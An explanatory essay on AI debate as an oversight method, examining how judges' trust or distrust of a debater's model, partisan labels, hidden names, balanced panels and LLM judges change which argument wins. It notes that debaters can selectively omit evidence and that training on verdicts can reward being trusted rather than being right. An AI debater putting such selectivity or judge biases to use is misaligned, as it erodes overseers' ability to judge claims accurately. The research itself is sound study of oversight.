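In an AI debate, a discount matters only if it changes which debater the judge picks. No debate experiment appears to have tested this directly by varying which model or company the judges thought was behind a debater. In the two largest belief-focused experiments with human judges, both debaters ran on the same model. The existing experiments do show how judges behave when they already have an opinion on the question.

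### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans as judges, half of whom accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges first gave their own verdict on factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions they then followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o and could question either. In another 448 they questioned a single GPT-4o "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was right.

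Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped mainstream judges (64.2% to 71.1%) and sceptics (62.0% to 69.0%) about equally.

The consultant's results show why an opponent is useful. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were right. Across all their sessions, mainstream judges switched from right to wrong 22.9% of the time with a consultant and 8.6% in a debate.

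The sceptics in this study distrusted certain conclusions rather than a speaker. Every judge faced the same two copies of GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the results what effect a partisan reputation would have had. The judges' own politics may have mattered little, but the evidence for this is very slight. When Rahman and colleagues modelled accuracy in the debates, their variable-selection procedure led them to account for where judges lived instead of their political stance.

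A larger experiment gave similar results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose them so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but didn't improve after a session with a single consultant.

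That 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below 50%. Judges who lost all confidence in their beliefs and guessed at random would have improved by almost nine points. More than four in ten judges still picked the wrong side. Rahman and colleagues cite an older experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges reached up to 88% accuracy, but those questions tested reading comprehension, and few people have strong feelings about the plot of a story.

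These experiments, all on questions with known answers, suggest that judges can fairly often accept a conclusion they dislike when the better argument supports it. The experiments don't show whether judges would do the same when they dislike the debater.

### What assigned sides change

Outside a debate, the side a chatbot takes is part of the evidence, and a predictable answer deserves less weight. In a debate with assigned sides, the experimenter decides which debater defends a rise in the minimum wage. That debater would have defended it whether or not it was a good idea, so its position is not evidence and the judge has nothing to discount. Assigning sides removes the discount only if she knows they were assigned and keeps that in mind while reading.

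Letting the debaters choose their sides might not give her much more information, because a model's choice may reveal more about its audience than about what it would otherwise answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded four models' usual answers to moral and other subjective questions. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it preferred to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

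Two reasons for a discount remain. The first is that a debater can select its evidence, and the judge often can't check what it left out. An opponent reduces this problem by supplying the missing facts, but only if it has them. Two copies of a model trained on the same one-sided set of articles about rent control may both lack the same study. Giving the debaters outside sources to cite, as Rahman and colleagues did, should help.

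The other reason is a plausible suspicion that the model argues one side less well. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required debaters to stick to an assigned line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. In the 2025 experiment on subjective questions, all four models won more often when their side matched their usual answer.

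The judge's own opinions could also explain that second result. The judge was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with 84.5% agreement across repeated verdicts in one format. If Haiku shared many of the debaters' opinions, a debater defending its own usual answer was often defending the judge's too. When Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare single arguments without telling it which ones matched a model's usual answer, it generally rated the arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant. It's therefore uncertain whether a slanted model argues worse for its usual answer or against it.

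Even if the suspicion is right, it doesn't justify marking down the weaker performance a second time. Suppose a judge thinks ChatGPT makes a poor case for conservative positions. She can already see that the case in front of her is poor. She might reasonably make an allowance in its favour, since a better advocate could have made a stronger case. That allowance has the same effect as a penalty on the liberal side, and it depends on which side is being argued, not on which copy of the model argues it.

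### Three cases with invented numbers

The effect of a discount depends on whether it applies to both debaters, one debater, or one side of the question. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any debate experiment.

Suppose that a judge who applies no discount picks the better argument 73% of the time. That is odds of about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the better argument has a *log-odds* advantage of 1. A discount can shrink this advantage or subtract from it:

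chance that the better argument wins = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* − *b*))).

Here *w* is the weight the judge gives to both arguments, which is 1 if she applies no discount. She applies the penalty *b* only to the debater with the better argument, and *b* is negative if she gives that debater a bonus.

| Debaters and discount | *w* | *b* | Better argument wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1 | 0 | 73% |
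| Copies of one distrusted model, both discounted | 0.72 | 0 | 67% |
| Different models, penalty on the better debater | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Different models, bonus for the better debater | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| Copies of one model, better argument on the penalized side | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Copies of one model, better argument on the other side | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |

In the first case, both debaters are copies of a model the judge distrusts, and she gives each one's arguments 28% less weight, the reduction DiGiuseppe and Robison found for a strong partisan warning. Neither debater gains an advantage, but the judge makes about six more mistakes per hundred debates because the arguments now sway her less while everything else sways her as much as before.

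Her prior opinion is one of those things. If she starts 0.8 against the better argument on the log-odds scale, that argument wins 55% of the time at full weight but only 48% after the discount. Distrusting both debaters equally can therefore leave her close to her original opinion.

In the second case, the debaters are different models and the judge distrusts one of them. The better argument wins 62% of the time when the distrusted model makes it and 82% of the time when the other model does. If each model has the better argument in half of the debates, the judge is right 72% of the time, almost the same as without a discount. But the model she trusts wins 60% of the debates when it should win half. An experimenter who counted only correct verdicts would probably miss this, and a developer who trained models on the judge's verdicts would be rewarding them partly for being trusted.

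A penalty of 0.5 amounts to 12 percentage points when the arguments are equally good. For comparison, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The same paper's result with a "Chinese" label suggests that the penalty for a label could also be close to zero.

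In the third case, both debaters are again copies of one model, but the judge takes 0.5 off whichever copy argues the liberal side, perhaps because she expects a liberal model to be especially selective when arguing that side. The liberal side then wins 62% of the debates in which it has the better argument, compared with 82% for the conservative side. Using the same model twice doesn't cancel this penalty, because it depends on which side a copy argues. Over many debates, conservative positions would win more often than their arguments deserved.

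### Hiding the debaters' names

The simplest remedy is to show the judge two arguments marked only A and B. Decent evidence suggests that names and labels can interfere with how people judge an argument. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 Americans rate the logic of comments on news articles. Some of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition, and the researchers gave the same comments different labels. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under a "written by human" label, 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

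The trusted label helped bad arguments but not good ones. If partisan reputations work the same way, the main danger in a debate is that a judge will overlook a flaw in the worse argument because she likes the debater's name. In the formula, this has the same effect as a penalty on the better argument. The comparison is loose because Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose topics with little political charge, and their participants did not have to choose between two arguments.

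Party labels can change how people read a single sentence. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment in which human coders decided whether statements about immigration were positive, negative or neutral. Coders were more likely to call a statement positive if it carried the Greens' name and negative if it carried the right-wing FPÖ's. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference. This resembles how people split over Grok but not over Perplexity, and it suggests that concealment matters most for models with a strong political image.

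Hiding a model's name doesn't work if readers can identify the model from its text, and readers in the blinded surveys could see a political slant without knowing the name. In a debate, each argument is supposed to favor one side, so its direction doesn't identify the model. But a debater that repeatedly concedes points when arguing one side, or hedges only on that side, may still reveal a slant.

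Judges may also guess wrongly which model is speaking. Someone who reads a firm conservative argument might assume that Grok wrote it and trust it more or less as a result. Experimenters could find out how common this is by asking judges, after the verdict, which model they thought had written each side. If the guesses were no better than chance but still predicted the verdicts, then even with the names hidden, judges would have been influenced by the reputation of whichever model they imagined had written each side.

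If the same model argues both sides, the judge can know its name without being able to use it to favour either debater. This deals with the second of the three cases, but not with the overall loss of weight in the first or the penalty that depends on the side argued in the third. It also makes the debaters more likely to share gaps in knowledge. Two different models with hidden names might expose more omissions, but the judge might recognize one of them.

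### Balanced panels and general warnings

Another option is to accept judges' partisan reactions and put equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on a panel. Suppose a Republican takes 0.5 off the debater with the better argument and a Democrat adds 0.5. The Republican then votes for that debater 62% of the time and the Democrat 82%, which averages 72%, so their reactions nearly cancel.

The two adjustments cancel only because they are equal and opposite. If the Republican takes off 0.8 and the Democrat adds only 0.2, the figures are 55% and 77%, and the average falls to 66%. If both take something off, a balanced panel has the same problem as a single judge. This could easily happen, since Democrats also see a left lean in most models and may not add anything.

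*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI judges that its own tests had placed on the left, in the centre and on the right. On a scale where a clearly left-leaning text averaged 50 and a clearly right-leaning one −62, the judges gave a balanced text an average of 15.5, with little difference between them. Choosing judges from across the available range didn't put their average in the middle. However, this was a single text, and it may have leaned slightly left.

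Adding judges reduces the effect of random mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 67% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 75% of the time, which more than makes up for the loss in the first case. But a larger panel reinforces an error that its members share. If every judge penalizes the better debater by 1.2, each is right only 45% of the time, and a majority of three is right 43% of the time.

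In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, combining the votes of several human judges gave the best results. The accuracy of group verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. The researchers formed these verdicts afterwards from individual answers and didn't balance the groups by party. Discussing a debate in small groups didn't improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Members of a partisan panel would probably do better to vote separately, which would also spare them from defending their party in front of each other.

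A general warning that AI can be biased probably wouldn't do much in a debate, since the undirected message that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested had no detectable effect on persuasion. A warning that did reduce persuasion could make matters worse. The AI-literacy warnings discussed earlier cut persuasion by 48%. If they reduced the weight given to both debaters by that much, *w* would be 0.52 and the better argument would win 63% of the time, a larger loss than in the first case.

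Such a warning is meant for someone facing a single persuader with nobody to contradict it. In a debate, the opponent already contradicts it, and blanket suspicion mostly makes the judge rely on her prior views. It would make more sense to tell her that the sides were assigned, so she shouldn't hold a debater's position against it. Researchers could easily test that instruction.

### Whether the judge should know who is speaking

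Hiding a speaker's identity can also remove evidence. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that ignoring the source is a debatable policy, not a neutral default. When people can't verify a claim directly, they can learn something from who makes it and what the speaker sacrifices by making it. One of Loi's examples is a conservative institute's support for a carbon tax, which is informative for the same reason as a surprising newspaper endorsement.

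This example depends on the speaker arguing against its own interests, which a model doesn't do when its side is assigned. If an experimenter tells a conservative-sounding model to argue for a carbon tax, a judge who gives it extra credit for honesty is making a mistake. Loi also accepts that source-independence is appropriate where people can inspect a claim for themselves. A debate is meant to help the judge do this by having an opponent point out the step that fails.

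A judge can't always decide on the arguments alone. If one debater cites a study she can't read and the other disputes it, she has to decide whom to believe, and it would help her to know that one of them often invents citations. The organizers could tell her what share of each debater's past citations were accurate, without naming the debater or its developer. A debater's reputation for favoring one party would be a poor substitute for that record.

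The judge has the strongest case for knowing which company built a debater when that company has a stake in the answer. In a debate about whether the government should restrict AI companies' political donations, or whether a certain company's models are safe to release, most people would want to know that an affected company had built one of the debaters. Hiding the developer's name would also be hard to defend if the developer ran the debate and used the verdict in public.

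A two-stage verdict would address some of these concerns. The judge would first decide without knowing the names, then learn them and either keep her verdict or change it and give a reason. This fits Loi's main demand, which is to assess the source separately from the strength of the argument. It would also measure the effect of the name, since every change of verdict would be recorded. But judges who knew their changes were counted might be reluctant to make any, so the measured effect could be too small.

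### When the judge is another model

Human judges are slow, so developers may want a language model to decide most debates. A model doesn't belong to a political party, but it might still be influenced by names.

It isn't clear that models are better judges than people. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate their human participants, using the same demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. The simulated judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's persona, compared with 70.1% for the real people. But in debates, the simulated judges reached the same verdict as their human counterparts only about two-thirds of the time, so a simulated Republican may not be a reliable substitute for a real one in a test of partisan discounts.

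In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Sonnet to hold a false general belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it. The debate seems to have reinforced the assigned belief.

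*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) is the largest test of source labels. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, an unspecified language model or one of the four models.

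When the statements had no named source, average agreement with them was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's Chinese-made model, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

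Model names could also matter. DeepSeek gave 50% to similar statements about Taiwan when it saw no source, but 0% when it was told that it had written them itself, although Grok 2 had written them. These examples look more like a reaction to a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion than dislike of a nationality. This is a particular problem in a debate, where one debater may have to argue for a view that doesn't fit its reputation.

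Loi found a similar pattern with political organizations. In a preregistered test, five chat models and a separate evaluation system rated the same arguments attributed to different sources. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about AI policy based on national security an average of 0.36 out of 1 when it came from CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. An argument based on civil rights got 0.74 from CODEPINK and 0.72 from College Republicans. The model marked CODEPINK down heavily for the argument one wouldn't expect from it, rather than simply favoring one organization. GPT-4o and the evaluation system showed much smaller effects.

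A debate judge that behaved like GPT-6 Sol wouldn't treat two copies of Grok equally in a debate about the minimum wage. The copy assigned to defend an increase would be arguing out of character and might lose marks for it. This is the third case again, and giving both debaters the same name wouldn't remove the penalty. Nobody has shown that this happens in a debate. Loi's test had no opponent. It also had no source-free condition, so its results can't show whether CODEPINK received a penalty or College Republicans received a bonus.

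Labels without political meaning have smaller and less consistent effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to give the writing in four documents a mark out of ten, and changed only the author's name in the filename. Across 10,944 marks, changing the name typically shifted the mark by 0.1 to 0.2 points, in a direction that varied with the document. Sonnet gave one text 0.56 points less under Claude's name than under a rival's, and another 0.75 points more. An average over many texts can therefore hide a large effect on a single text.

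Other studies have found more consistent preferences. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by an ordinary human, a language model and an unknown source. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the label on research proposals separately from their actual source and found that the label shifted the scores, though it shifted feasibility scores in the opposite direction.

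By contrast, Nahar and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave comments about the same ratings under human and AI labels, while people did not. The results may differ partly because Popov repeated each request 152 times and could detect very small shifts. The topics probably matter too. The label "a person from China" on a statement about Taiwan gives a model a position to compare with the argument, but a bare "human" or "AI" label on an apolitical comment does not.

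Developers can check an AI judge more thoroughly than a human one. A release on idw, a German science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study advises users to run the same request with and without the source and to treat a changed result as a warning sign. It also suggests scoring evidence, logic, clarity and counterarguments separately. Developers can repeat the label-swapping test on a model in a fresh session, whereas a person who has read a debater's name can't forget it for a second reading. Since the effect of a name can change from one text to the next, developers would have to repeat the test for every debate whose verdict they intend to use.
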